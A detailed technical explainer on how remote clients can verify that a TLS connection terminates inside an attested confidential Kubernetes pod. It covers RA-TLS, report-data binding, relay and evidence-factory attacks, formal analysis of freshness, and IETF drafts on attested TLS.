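# How a remote client can know that its connection ends in an attested confidential pod

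## What does a confidential pod prove, and what does it leave open about the connection?

A confidential pod is a group of software containers that run together inside one virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the owner of the hardware. This lets a company run a program on rented computers without trusting the firm that rents them out. The processor can also produce a signed statement of what software the virtual machine runs, and a client anywhere on the internet can check the signature. But the statement covers only the virtual machine, so a client that has checked it may still be exchanging data with some other computer. Protocol designers have proposed several ways to tie the statement to the connection, mostly by combining this kind of proof with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

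### The protected virtual machine

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is memory and execution that the processor protects, so that neither the machine's owner nor its host software should be able to read or alter what is inside. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each make a whole virtual machine a TEE. NVIDIA's documentation, which covers pods on both, describes encrypted memory with integrity verification. The protected virtual machine is the *guest*. The *host* is everything outside it: the physical machine, the hypervisor that starts and schedules virtual machines, the cluster's management software and the network path.

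Many operators use Kubernetes to run containers (programs packaged with their dependencies) across a cluster of machines. The smallest unit Kubernetes deploys is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. The open-source project Confidential Containers runs each pod in its own TEE-protected guest, and its *Design Overview* explains why. A TEE around a whole cluster node would include the cluster's management agent, which would give an attacker more software to target. If each container had its own TEE, traffic between cooperating containers would have to cross the untrusted host. With the boundary at the pod, the pod's internal network stays inside the guest, so a program in the pod can receive encrypted bytes from outside, decrypt them, and pass the plain text to another container in the pod without the host seeing it.

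Red Hat (2026) describes the same arrangement in its OpenShift product. The trusted computing base, the set of components on which the protection depends, excludes the host, the hypervisor and the cluster's operators, but it is still larger than in some other designs. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, compares pods with tools that wrap a single application in a TEE, where the user trusts only the application and the wrapper. A confidential pod adds a guest operating system and several helper programs to what the user must trust.

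Some threats remain wherever the boundary is drawn. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) lists hardware side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), attackers who get into the guest through an unpatched flaw in a container image, and denial of service, which is possible because the host schedules the guest and can refuse to run it.

### A confidential document on a rented cluster

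Suppose an AI agent needs a summary of a confidential contract. It sends the contract to inference.example, the address of an inference service, which is a program that runs a language model on request. The service runs in a confidential pod on a rented cluster. The service's developer has published fingerprints of the software so that anyone can recognise a correct copy.

In this example, the cluster's operator controls the host and the network. Ordinary Kubernetes practice trusts the infrastructure provider, but Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* notes that this assumption no longer holds in confidential computing. The operator can read, drop, alter and redirect every packet. It can put its own server in the path and start more pods, including genuine confidential pods built from the same image. It cannot read the guest's memory, take keys out of it or forge the processor's signature.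 The example assumes that the agent's own machine is sound, and that the software in the pod has the right fingerprints and does what its developer intended. The agent does not know whether its connection reaches that software.

### Evidence and report data

A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the measured software or configuration changes. *Evidence* is a statement, signed with a hardware-rooted key, that contains the guest's measurements and a value supplied by the caller.

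AMD and Intel processors produce the report differently. On AMD machines, a separate core called the AMD Secure Processor builds and signs it. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for judging such reports, calls the signing key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. AMD's firmware derives that key from secrets unique to the chip. On Intel machines, the processor produces a local report, then a small protected program called the quoting enclave signs it. The signed version is called a *quote*.

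A signature is useful only to someone who has a reason to trust the key behind it. The reason here is a chain of certificates that ends at the processor's maker. In the chain that Intel documents, a root certificate authority stands above an intermediate authority, which issues the certificate for an individual platform. A checker who already holds Intel's root certificate can follow the chain down to the quote. According to Intel, the checks on a quote can include four things:

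- the signature and its certificate chain, which show that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote
- the version level of the platform's own security components
- the guest's measurements, compared with the expected ones
- the report data.

*Report data* is a 64-byte field that the caller fills in, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Software in the guest passes 64 bytes to the hardware, which returns evidence whose signature covers them. Phala, which hosts confidential virtual machines, lists public keys and nonces (random challenges a checker sends so it can recognise a new answer) among the common contents. Anything longer than 64 bytes goes in as a hash. A SHA-512 hash fills the field, while a SHA-256 hash takes half and leaves room for a 32-byte nonce. A *binder* is a value placed in this field to tie the evidence to a key, a challenge or a connection.

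The hardware signs these bytes without interpreting them. If they are the hash of a public key, the signature shows that a caller in the guest submitted that hash. The guest software must ensure that it submits only hashes of keys it holds. The rest of the evidence has no field for a domain name or the far end of a TLS session, and a valid certificate chain does not show whose building the processor is in.

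### Who judges the evidence

Few clients want to keep lists of good measurements and processor versions. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the reference model of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), divides the work among three roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* evaluates the evidence using *endorsements* (typically a manufacturer's certificate for the signing key) and *reference values* (the expected measurements), then issues an attestation result. The *relying party* uses that result to decide what to do. In the example, the pod is the attester, and the agent, or the client software it uses, is the relying party.

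The pod's evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the pod gives its evidence to the client, which forwards it to a verifier without examining it and receives a result, much as an employer asks a former employer about an applicant. In the passport model, the pod sends its evidence to the verifier beforehand, obtains a signed result and presents that to the client, much as a traveller shows a border officer a passport rather than the birth certificate used to obtain it. A client can also act as its own verifier, which is a background check without a third party.

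Both routes have drawbacks. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) describes the background check as essential where freshness matters most, but this route shows an outside verifier which client is contacting which service, and when. The paper describes the passport as better for performance and for cases where the client cannot reach the verifier. However, a passport result may be old, because the pod can cache it and present it to many clients. On both routes, the client has to trust the verifier and so needs a key or certificate to recognise it.

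When a confidential pod starts, Trustee, the companion service to Confidential Containers, verifies the guest. The relying party in that exchange is a key broker, which releases secrets such as image decryption keys once the guest passes. The client takes no part in the exchange, so it still needs its own evidence or attestation result.

### How a TLS connection gets its keys

The current specification is Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a minor revision that replaced the earlier text in July 2026 and kept the version number. Before any application data flows, the two ends go through a handshake. In its usual form, where only the server authenticates itself, the steps are these:

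1. **ClientHello.** The client sends a random nonce and a *key share*, the public half of a key pair for this connection alone. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange the client picks a secret number *x* and sends *gˣ*, where *g* is a public value.
2. **ServerHello.** The server picks its own secret *y* and replies with a nonce and the key share *gʸ*. Both ends can now compute *gˣʸ*, which an eavesdropper who saw only the two shares cannot. Keys derived from this shared secret encrypt the rest of the handshake. The client does not yet know with whom it shares the secret.
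3. **Certificate.** The server sends its certificate, which contains a long-term public key. The matching private key is the *TLS identity key*.
4. **CertificateVerify.** The server uses the TLS identity key to sign a hash of all the handshake messages so far. Since these include both nonces and both key shares, the signature fits this handshake and no other.
5. **Finished.** The server sends a message authentication code, a keyed checksum, over the whole handshake. Only a party to the shared secret can compute it, so it ties the identity in the certificate to the keys of the exchange. The client checks it and answers with a Finished message of its own.

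Both ends then derive the *traffic keys*, which encrypt the application data, from the shared secret and a hash of the messages from ClientHello to the server's Finished. Two connections to the same server therefore have unrelated keys. A client that resumes an earlier session can use a shorter handshake, in which a secret from that session authenticates the server and the server sends neither Certificate nor CertificateVerify.

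The same derivation yields one more secret, the exporter secret, from which an application can obtain values for its own purposes:

```
TLS-Exporter(label, context, length) =
    HKDF-Expand-Label(Derive-Secret(exporter_secret, label, ""),
                      "exporter", Hash(context), length)
```

The two functions on the right are one-way key derivations. The label names the purpose, and the context is any extra data the application mixes in. The output is called an *exporter value*. Only the client and the server of a connection can compute its exporter value, and both get the same one. Someone who later learns the value cannot recover the session's secrets from it.

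Rescorla also states that if only the server authenticates itself, an attacker can open its own connection to that server. The attacker's session keys and exporter values will differ from those of any honest client. An operator that sits between the agent and the pod, with a separate TLS connection to each, therefore has two sets of keys and two exporter values that do not match.

### Two separate questions

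A certificate authority issues a web certificate to associate a public key with a domain name, normally after checking that the applicant controls the name. By validating the certificate for inference.example and the signature in CertificateVerify, the agent confirms that the other end can use the matching private key, but learns nothing about the software there. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF working group that is trying to standardise the combination of attestation and TLS, points out that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. The certificate also doesn't show where the private key is. The key may be in the pod, or on a load balancer that ends TLS before the traffic reaches the pod.

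If the certificate chain is valid, the measurements match and the report data contains the agent's nonce, the attestation evidence shows that a guest with the published software is running on a genuine processor and has answered the agent's challenge. It doesn't show that the agent's connection ends in that guest, because an operator can relay genuine evidence over a connection that it controls.

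Before it sends the contract, then, the agent has to know whether such a pod exists and whether that pod holds the keys of this connection. Checking the certificate and the evidence separately doesn't show who holds the keys, because both checks will pass even if the certificate belongs to one machine and the evidence to another. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) describes the missing requirement as a guarantee that the channel "actually terminates inside the TEE". Ritz and colleagues more exactly define an *attested channel* as one where at least one endpoint has produced evidence, a verifier has appraised it, and cryptography binds it to the session so that nobody can replay the appraisal in another session or transfer it to another endpoint.

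"The keys of this connection" include the TLS identity key, which signs the handshake, and the traffic keys, which decrypt the contract. TLS does not require them to be on the same machine. A front-end server can carry out the key exchange itself and send the handshake hash to another machine to be signed. It can then read everything the agent sends. For the contract to stay confidential, the server's side of the key exchange must take place inside the guest, and the traffic keys must not leave it.

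## How does a key generated inside the guest tie a TLS certificate to the pod?

If only the attested guest has the private key that matches a certificate, a valid handshake signature shows that the guest took part. RA-TLS (remote attestation TLS), which engineers at Intel Labs published in 2018, relies on this. The protected software generates the key itself, and the certificate carries evidence about the key.

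### The server's side

In a confidential pod, the guest completes the first four of these steps before any client connects:

1. **Generate a key pair.** When the guest starts, its software generates a new key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. This is the TLS identity key.
2. **Hash the public key.** The software submits the hash to the processor as report data.
3. **Obtain evidence.** The processor returns evidence whose signature covers both the hash and the guest's measurements.
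4. **Build a certificate.** X.509, the standard certificate format, allows extra fields called extensions. The software puts the evidence in an extension and signs the certificate with its own new key, which makes the certificate *self-signed*.
5. **Sign the handshake.** When a client connects, the guest sends the certificate and signs the handshake messages in CertificateVerify.

The last signature links the evidence to the connection. An operator that replaces the guest's key share with its own needs a new signature, which it can't make without the private key.

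Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, put the evidence in the certificate because this leaves TLS unchanged. They wrote prototypes for three common TLS libraries, all of which let an application supply its own function for checking certificates. A new TLS message field would have meant changing each library. The drawback is that the certificate grows from about 1,100 bytes for a typical website to at least 11,000 with the kind of evidence suited to data centres. Much of the difference is certificate chains and revocation lists that seldom change, so a client could fetch them separately and cache them.

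### The client's checks

The client makes five checks, in the order below. Each one stops a different substitution.

| Check | What a client that skips it would accept |
|---|---|
| The signature on the evidence leads to the processor maker's root certificate | Evidence that the operator invented in ordinary software, with any measurements it likes |
| The maker has not revoked any key in the chain, and the platform's security version is recent enough | Evidence from a processor with leaked keys or a known flaw that exposes guest memory |
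| The report data contains the hash of the certificate's public key | Genuine evidence that the operator copied from the pod into a certificate for its own key |
| The measurements match the expected ones, and debug mode is off | A genuine guest that runs the operator's program, or one whose memory the operator can inspect |
| The signature in CertificateVerify matches the certificate's public key | The pod's real certificate, sent by someone who doesn't have the private key |

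The TLS library makes the last check, and the application has to arrange the others. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, says that RA-TLS removes complex verification logic from the application, but an important part remains there. In the sample code by Knauth and colleagues, the RA-TLS library verifies the evidence, and the application compares the measurements after the handshake, because only the application has the list of programs it should accept. If the developer omits this comparison, the client accepts any program in a genuine TEE.

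### From security chips to confidential virtual machines

The idea of putting the server's key into the attested data is older than TEEs in processors. It came from work on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs a record of the software a computer has loaded. *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) describes a compromised server that proves its own identity over SSL, the predecessor of TLS, but forwards the client's attestation challenge to a healthy machine. The client receives a genuine answer about the wrong computer and can't detect this, even if the challenge travels inside the SSL connection. The paper proposes adding the server's SSL public key or certificate to the record that the TPM signs. A forwarded answer would then contain the healthy machine's key, and the client would notice that it doesn't match the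 key used in its SSL connection.

Goldman and colleagues also considered a thief who steals the SSL private key. They proposed an extra certificate that pairs the domain name with the TPM's signing key, and argued that the stolen key would then be useless without the TPM. Weinhold and colleagues disagree, because a thief who can reach the genuine machine can forward its TPM's answer along with the extra certificate, which is the same for every connection.

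The extra certificate meant that the SSL certificate no longer needed an outside authority's signature, so the IBM researchers made it self-signed, as RA-TLS later did. An ordinary virtual machine could not write to the TPM's record, so they had a privileged partition create each server's certificate and enter it there. In RA-TLS, the protected software obtains evidence about its own key directly.

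Intel designed RA-TLS for SGX, which protects an *enclave*, usually one application or part of one. *Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi and colleagues, 2024) lists four open-source projects that use it, including Intel's own SGX development kit and Gramine, which runs unmodified Linux programs in enclaves. The method also works for confidential virtual machines because their evidence has a report data field too, though the key then shares the TEE with a whole operating system. Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product for confidential Kubernetes pods, puts a hash of a client's nonce and the server's public key in that field, as does Cocos AI.

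### A handshake in full

Cocos AI is a platform on which several parties can compute on their combined data inside a confidential virtual machine. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, published its handshake with the source code. A command-line client connects to a server program in the guest, and the two proceed as follows:

1. The client generates a 64-byte random nonce, writes it as 128 hexadecimal characters and adds ".nonce". It sends the result in ClientHello, in the Server Name Indication field, where a TLS client normally puts the name of the website it wants.
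2. The server reads the nonce and generates a new key pair on P-256, a standard elliptic curve. It does this for every connection.
3. The server encodes the public key in a standard binary form, which takes 91 bytes, and appends the nonce. It hashes these 155 bytes (the symbol || means that one value follows the other):

```
report data = SHA3-512(public key || nonce)
```

4. The hash fills the report data exactly. The processor returns signed evidence, and the server places it in a certificate extension whose identifier indicates the type of platform.
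5. The client takes the public key from the certificate, appends the nonce it generated, computes the hash again and compares it with the report data. It also verifies the evidence up to AMD's or Intel's root and compares the other fields with a policy file, which can list measurements of the firmware and kernel, minimum version numbers and even a particular chip.

Comparing the hashes catches two kinds of fraud. The hashes won't match if the operator substitutes its own public key, or if it sends old evidence, which was made with a different nonce.

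Cocos AI used this flow up to version 0.8.2. It replaced the flow in 0.9.0 (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*) after a relay flaw was discovered (NVD, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*).

The client is written in Go and sets `InsecureSkipVerify`, which turns off the TLS library's checks of the certificate chain and the host name. The chain check would reject the certificate because it is either self-signed or issued by a private authority, and the host-name check would fail because the name field contains a nonce. The library still checks the handshake signature, and a function supplied by Cocos AI performs the remaining checks.

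This makes the connection's security depend heavily on one function. In the self-signed mode, the function verifies the certificate against a trust list that contains only that same certificate, so any certificate with a consistent signature passes this check. Only the checks on the evidence distinguish the pod from an impostor. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in this function would leave the connection completely unverified. For example, if the function returned success when the evidence was missing, the client would accept any server. Ordinary testing would not reveal the fault, because the client would still work normally with genuine servers. A certificate from a private authority reduces the risk because the client makes a second check that doesn't depend on the evidence.

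Another drawback of a self-signed certificate, as Knauth and colleagues point out, is that no authority has confirmed that the key belongs to the domain name. With this flow, the agent in the contract example could verify what software it had reached, but not whether that software was associated with inference.example.

### Three premises and four hard cases

To conclude from the evidence that its connection ends in the guest, the client has to accept three premises:

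- The guest generated the key, so nobody outside had it beforehand.
- The private key never leaves the guest.
- The measured code uses the key only to run this service's own TLS connections.

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sending evidence during the handshake, gives a similar list. According to the draft, the cryptography alone guarantees only that the TEE knows the key. The platform and the TLS software have to provide the rest, and a client might rely on published source code, formal verification or reproducible builds (builds that anyone can repeat to get identical software). In practice, the measurements identify a particular build, and somebody must have read its source code and confirmed that it generates the key and never exports it. Four ways of handling keys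 show how much depends on that reading.

If the developer puts the private key in the container image, anyone who downloads the image has the key. The operator can use the key to run its own server outside any TEE and send the certificate it received from a genuine pod. All five checks in the table pass, and the operator reads the contract. A nonce doesn't help, because the operator can forward it to the genuine pod and return the new evidence. If the developer encrypts the image and a key broker releases the decryption key only to verified guests, the operator no longer has the private key, but the developer still does, and every copy of the pod shares it.

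Many Kubernetes applications get their TLS keys from a Secret, an object that the cluster stores and gives to the pod as a file. The cluster's software belongs to the host, so the operator can copy the key on its way to the pod. This exposure is harder to notice than a key in the image, because the image contains only harmless-looking code that reads a file. Weinhold and colleagues observe that if a cloud provider's infrastructure handles the TLS private key, the client again has to trust the provider. A key broker can instead send the key to the guest over a channel that the host can't read. But the guest didn't generate the key, so the client must still trust whoever runs the broker and anyone else who holds a copy.

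The host may also hand the guest a key at start-up. Sheffer and colleagues warn that a platform could generate the key outside the TEE, and that a client can't detect this without further safeguards. One safeguard is a build that can't import keys. If the measurements match such a build, the key was generated inside the TEE. If a build can either generate or import a key, and the measurements don't cover which it does, the evidence is the same in both cases. The guest also needs random numbers that the operator can't predict, because otherwise the operator could compute the key.

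In a *split* TLS stack, the guest generates the key and never releases it, but TLS software on the host gets the guest to sign with it. All five of the client's checks pass, yet the host has the traffic keys and can read the contract. The draft by Sheffer and colleagues allows both this arrangement and the *monolithic* one, in which all the TLS software runs inside the TEE. The draft requires the TEE to confirm that the binder matches the key it holds, so that the host cannot obtain evidence for some other key. Sheffer and colleagues note that this doesn't secure TLS software outside the TEE. The agent needs a build that contains the whole TLS stack and has no interface for outside programs to request signatures.

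A monolithic guest that generates its own key can still leak it. Weinhold and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that let remote attackers read a server's memory. Knauth and colleagues limit the exposure by generating a new key at every start and never writing it to disk. They also prefer Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which prevents a thief from using a stolen identity key to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The thief can still impersonate the pod on new connections as long as clients accept the certificate.

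### Evidence made in advance and evidence made on request

An RA-TLS server obtains evidence when it generates its key, then sends the same certificate to every client. The handshake signature covers each client's new nonce, so the client knows that someone is using the private key now. But the evidence may be months old, and since then the processor's maker may have revoked the platform, or someone may have stolen the key.

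Knauth and colleagues use validity periods to deal with old evidence. The certificate includes platform information and revocation lists with validity periods, and the client can reject them if they seem too old or fetch newer lists itself. A client that runs in an enclave may have no trustworthy clock for checking the dates. They also point out that self-signed certificates make short expiry times practical, because the server can replace one without asking a certificate authority. The projects that adopted RA-TLS didn't use short expiry times. Sardar and colleagues found that Gramine's certificates expire at the end of 2030, and those of Open Enclave and Intel's SGX libraries at the end of 2050.

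The alternative is to include the client's nonce in the evidence. *RATLS* (Walther, Weinhold and Roitzsch, 2022), which is separate from Intel's design despite its name, treats this as essential because an attacker could otherwise intercept a valid report and replay it. Cocos AI includes the nonce and also generates a new key for each connection. A key stolen after the connection closes is useless with the next client, whose nonce will be different.

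With a certificate prepared in advance, the connection has to wait for the handshake and the appraisal of the evidence, according to *Attested TLS* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2024). Making the evidence during the handshake takes longer because the connection also has to wait for the hardware to generate it.

Session resumption can undo the benefit of a nonce, because the server sends no certificate and the client has no evidence to check. Walther and colleagues address this by having the two sides exchange secrets during the original session. The server *seals* its secret, so the security hardware will release it only to the same software that stored it. When the client reconnects, the server must return the secret, which it can't do if its software has changed.

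### The formal analysis of 2024

RA-TLS was in use for six years before anyone analysed it formally. In *Towards Validation of TLS 1.3 Formal Model and Vulnerabilities in Intel's RA-TLS*, Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024) reported weaknesses in its attestation and TLS authentication, which Intel acknowledged. They used ProVerif, a program that assumes the cryptography is perfect and searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker who controls the network break a stated property.

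Their slides from July 2024 describe the model. The attacker may or may not have the server's TLS private key, but never has the key that signs evidence. The researchers excluded attacks that depend on weak hash functions or weak Diffie–Hellman parameters. They then tested two properties. *Server authentication* means that whenever a client completes a handshake, the server took part in that same handshake. *Freshness* has this form:

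```
for every piece of evidence e:
    inj-event(Accepted(e))  ==>  inj-event(Sent(e))
```

The prefix "inj" requires a one-to-one match, so each time a client accepts a piece of evidence, the server must have sent it on a separate occasion. The researchers tested RA-TLS as it stands, then a version in which the signed evidence also includes the client's TLS nonce.

| Property | RA-TLS, key safe | RA-TLS, key leaked | With client's nonce, key safe | With client's nonce, key leaked |
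|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness of evidence | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Server authentication | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |

ProVerif found in less than two seconds that freshness fails even if the key stays secret. In its example, the server sends its certificate once, and the attacker passes it to two clients, both of which accept the evidence. Server authentication still holds, so the attacker can't complete a handshake in the server's place, and the agent would never send the attacker the contract. But if the key also leaks, an attacker with the key and an old certificate can impersonate the server until the certificate expires.

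The nonce prevents the reuse of old evidence even after the key leaks. It does not restore server authentication, because an attacker with the key can sign the handshake and obtain new evidence from the genuine server. The researchers also considered fixes that keep the certificate made in advance. Shorter validity periods would give the attacker less time. A client could also store a hash of all the evidence it has seen and refuse repeats, but it would then reject an honest server when reconnecting, unless it resumed the earlier session.

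These results depend on how well the model matches the real protocol. Intel's description of RA-TLS was incomplete and covered TLS 1.2, so the researchers filled the gaps from the source code and from discussions with other specialists. They first planned to extend an existing model of TLS 1.3 from the French research institute Inria. They found that the model's key derivation differed from the specification, an error its developers have since corrected. After a simple extension of that model ran for a month on a powerful server, the researchers wrote their own from scratch.

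## Which program inside the pod can speak for the attested container?

A matching key hash in the report data shows that some program in the guest submitted that hash. A pod often runs several programs, and the client in the contract example needs to reach the one that runs the language model. If another program in the pod can obtain evidence for its own key, it can make a certificate that passes all the client's checks.

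### One guest, several containers

A *sidecar* is a container that runs beside the main application and does a supporting job. Suppose the pod behind inference.example has three containers:

- The inference container runs the model and accepts unencrypted requests on port 8001.
- The TLS sidecar has the TLS identity key, decrypts the client's traffic and forwards it to port 8001.
- The logging container collects error messages and sends them to a monitoring service outside the pod.

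The pod's containers share an internal network, called a network namespace, and can reach each other at 127.0.0.1 (localhost), the address a computer uses for itself. The sidecar sends the decrypted contract to the model over this network. The host can't see the contract, but the logging container is on the same network.

The processor's launch measurement doesn't cover the containers. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that it usually covers only the virtual machine's firmware. Measured direct boot adds the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, but the containers start after these are loaded. Confidential Containers uses the same generic guest image for every workload, which makes the image easier to check. Because the image is the same, two pods that run different containers can have identical launch measurements.

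### How a container requests evidence

In Confidential Containers, a guest program called the Attestation Agent obtains evidence from the hardware. Containers reach it through a small web server that also runs in the guest. To turn this feature on, according to Confidential Containers' *Get Attestation*, the person who deploys the pod adds `agent.guest_components_rest_api=all` to the guest's kernel command line. A container can then send this request:

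```
curl http://127.0.0.1:8006/aa/evidence?runtime_data=xxxx
```

The caller chooses the runtime data, which becomes the report data. In the sample output in Confidential Containers' *api server rest*, which comes from a test without real TEE hardware, the report data is `eHh4eA==`. This is the base64 encoding of the four letters in the request, so the server copied them without checking what they mean.

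According to Confidential Containers' *Get Secret Resources*, the server is available throughout the pod's network namespace, so all three containers can make this request. The documented request includes no password or container name, so the evidence identifies the guest but not the container that asked for it.

The same server has a second function with the same limitation. On some hardware, it lets a container add entries to a log whose contents the evidence confirms. Confidential Containers' *Features* gives the format of an entry as a domain, an operation and some content. The caller supplies all three, so the logging container could write an entry that appears to come from the inference container.

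### A certificate for the logging container

The contract example has assumed so far that all the software in the pod does what its developer intended. Suppose instead that the logging container has a flaw, and that a specially written error message makes it run an attacker's code. The attacker is working with the cluster's operator. They can proceed as follows:

1. The attacker's code generates a key pair in the logging container.
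2. It sends the hash of the public key to port 8006 as runtime data.
3. It receives evidence with the pod's genuine measurements and the hash of its own key.
4. It puts the evidence in a certificate, then sends the certificate and the private key to the operator over the connection that normally carries error messages.
5. The operator redirects the client to its own server, which presents the certificate and signs the handshake. The server reads the contract and forwards it to the real pod, so the client still gets its summary.

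The client's five checks all pass, even if the client sends a nonce, because the operator can forward it to the logging container.

The operator may not need a flaw, because it could add its own container to the pod or run a command in an existing one. Administrators following the Confidential Containers troubleshooting instructions test the hardware by running the evidence request shown above with `kubectl exec`, the Kubernetes command that runs a program in a container from outside. If the guest accepts such commands, an operator can put the hash of its own key in the request. Galanou and colleagues add that Kubernetes extensions called mutating webhooks can insert sidecars into a pod without its owner's knowledge.

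With default settings, the operator can start another pod from the generic guest image, request evidence there and present that evidence as the inference pod's, without entering the inference pod. Confidential Containers calls this an "evidence factory" attack and acknowledges that pods belonging to different parties can produce interchangeable reports. *How to Build a Confidential Attestation Client* (Feldman-Fitzthum, 2023) points out that such an attack can compromise a whole service or deployment as well as a single guest.

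### Ways to stop it

Four measures could prevent the attack, but each has gaps. The table assumes the client checks the values each measure adds to the evidence.

| Measure | Operator adds a container | Operator runs a command in an existing container | Attacker takes over the logging container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured policy on containers and commands | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Evidence interface turned off | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
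| Caller identifier in the evidence | Stops it | Fails if the command runs in the container that the client expects | Stops it |
| One service per pod | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the two pods' evidence differs |

The policy lists the host requests that the Kata agent may accept. The agent is a program in the guest that starts containers and runs commands at the host's request. An example policy from Confidential Containers permits one web server image, identified by its hash, and rejects every command except `whoami`.

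The host passes the policy to the guest at launch in a configuration file called *init-data*. It also gives the processor a hash of the file, which appears in the evidence as HOSTDATA on AMD and MRCONFIGID on Intel. Software in the guest recalculates the hash and refuses to start the pod if the two differ. The operator can still supply a looser policy with its correct hash, but the evidence will then not contain the value the client expects. The client must therefore check this field as well as the launch measurement.

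Someone also has to read the policy, because several sample configurations from Confidential Containers accept every kind of request, including requests to run commands and to replace the policy itself. A client that accepts the hash of such a file gets no protection from the policy. NVIDIA also considers the operations that the host may request to be part of a complete attestation.

Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes how Contrast automatically generates a policy from the deployment files. The policy fixes each container's image and command-line arguments and prevents the host from running extra commands. However, the host can still start the containers in any order or leave some out, and the policy doesn't check the contents of volumes other than a container's own root file system. The operator could therefore change the settings of a TLS sidecar that reads them from a mounted file.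 The policy also doesn't restrict an attacker who has taken over an approved container, because it checks only the host's requests and not what running programs do.

Turning off the evidence interface is a more direct way to stop the logging container from requesting evidence. Some Confidential Containers images have it off by default, and it stays off if the setting is `resource` instead of `all`. The operator could turn it back on at launch, so the client needs evidence that covers the kernel's command line. Turning it off also stops the TLS sidecar from requesting evidence, so another trusted program in the guest has to do it. A program with enough privileges could still bypass the web server and request evidence directly from the hardware.

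The `resource` setting also creates a risk because it lets containers fetch secrets from the key broker through the same web server. If the broker delivers the TLS identity key this way, the logging container can request the key without any evidence of its own.

A caller identifier would let every container request evidence without letting one pass for another. The guest software could, for example, calculate the report data like this:

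```
report data = Hash(digest of the caller's image || caller's data)
```

The guest software must determine the image digest itself, because a container could report a false one. It must also identify the container that sent each request. The containers share a localhost address, so a connection from that address doesn't show which one sent the request. Giving each container a separate socket would solve this. The client then calculates the hash using the digest of the container that should have the TLS key, so evidence for the logging container doesn't match.

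Galanou and colleagues built a prototype with a similar purpose on AMD SEV-SNP. It uses small programs in the guest's kernel to record each workload's events separately, and the design requires every workload to have its own key pair so none can impersonate another. They had in mind virtual machines shared by several customers, where the risk is greater than in a guest with a single pod. Google takes a simpler approach in Confidential Space, its service for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the container image's digest as one of the claims, and a sample token from Google Cloud also includes the container's arguments and environment variables.

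The developer can also move the logging container to a separate pod. Its error messages then cross the untrusted host, so they need encryption. The separation is useful only if the two pods produce different evidence, since otherwise the logging pod can produce evidence that passes for the inference pod's. Confidential Containers recommends putting the key broker's public key in init-data, which distinguishes owners who use different brokers but not two pods that use the same one. Giving each pod a policy that names its own images does distinguish them, because the two policies have different hashes.

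In the contract example, the developer needs at least the measured policy, because without it the operator can add any program to the pod. The developer should combine the policy with one of the other measures, because a policy that approves the logging container can't protect the client from a flaw in that container.

### What the IETF drafts require

Two drafts for the IETF working group on attestation and TLS address this problem. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe a design that sends evidence after the TLS handshake. Here too, the cryptography alone shows only that the TEE knows the identity key, and the logging container's key meets this condition as well. The further guarantees that the draft lists include two about programs inside the guest:

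- The measurements must cover the TLS software, including the code that runs after the handshake.
- Only signed code may trigger the generation of evidence.

The rule about signed code would stop an operator from requesting evidence with its own program. It wouldn't stop the logging container if the developer had signed that image too, because the flaw would then be in approved code.

The draft by Sheffer and colleagues also covers approved code, recommending that separate applications in one TEE should not be able to impersonate each other through their evidence. Where several applications use attestation, the interface should add an identifier for the caller, either as a separate field or as part of a measurement, and the client should be able to tell the applications apart. Some TEEs accept a single value from the caller without checking it. For these, the draft proposes a *shim*, a thin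 layer of software between the TLS library and the TEE, and recommends measuring it along with the TLS library and the TEE. A client should also confirm that someone it trusts has endorsed the whole software stack, rather than rely on the hardware's root certificate alone.

The documented Confidential Containers interface doesn't meet either draft's requirements by itself. A measured policy can limit the pod to approved containers, which comes close to meeting the rule about signed code, but the interface doesn't add an identifier for the container that calls it.

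Neither draft makes these points strictly mandatory. In IETF documents, a capitalized "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, and Sheffer and colleagues use it throughout this list. Sardar and colleagues use a lower-case "must", which has no special meaning under the same convention.

### TLS in the application or in a sidecar

The developer of the inference service can put the TLS server in the inference program or in a sidecar. In both cases TLS ends inside the guest. If it ended at a proxy outside the guest, the proxy could expose the contract to the host.

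Contrast supports both arrangements. A container called the Initializer runs before the application, handles the attestation and obtains a certificate. According to Edgeless Systems' *Initializer*, this container provides the certificate to both the application container and the TLS sidecar. The certificate and private key are in a volume that exists only inside the guest. An application can load them as ordinary files, and Edgeless Systems' *Configure TLS* gives an example in about ten lines of Go. The developer must not mount this volume in the logging container, because that container could then read the private key.

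The same page recommends the sidecar for programs that are hard to configure with custom certificates, such as Java applications. The application needs little or no change, and many services can reuse the same carefully reviewed proxy. The private key can also stay out of the inference program, so a bug that exposes that program's memory wouldn't reveal the key.

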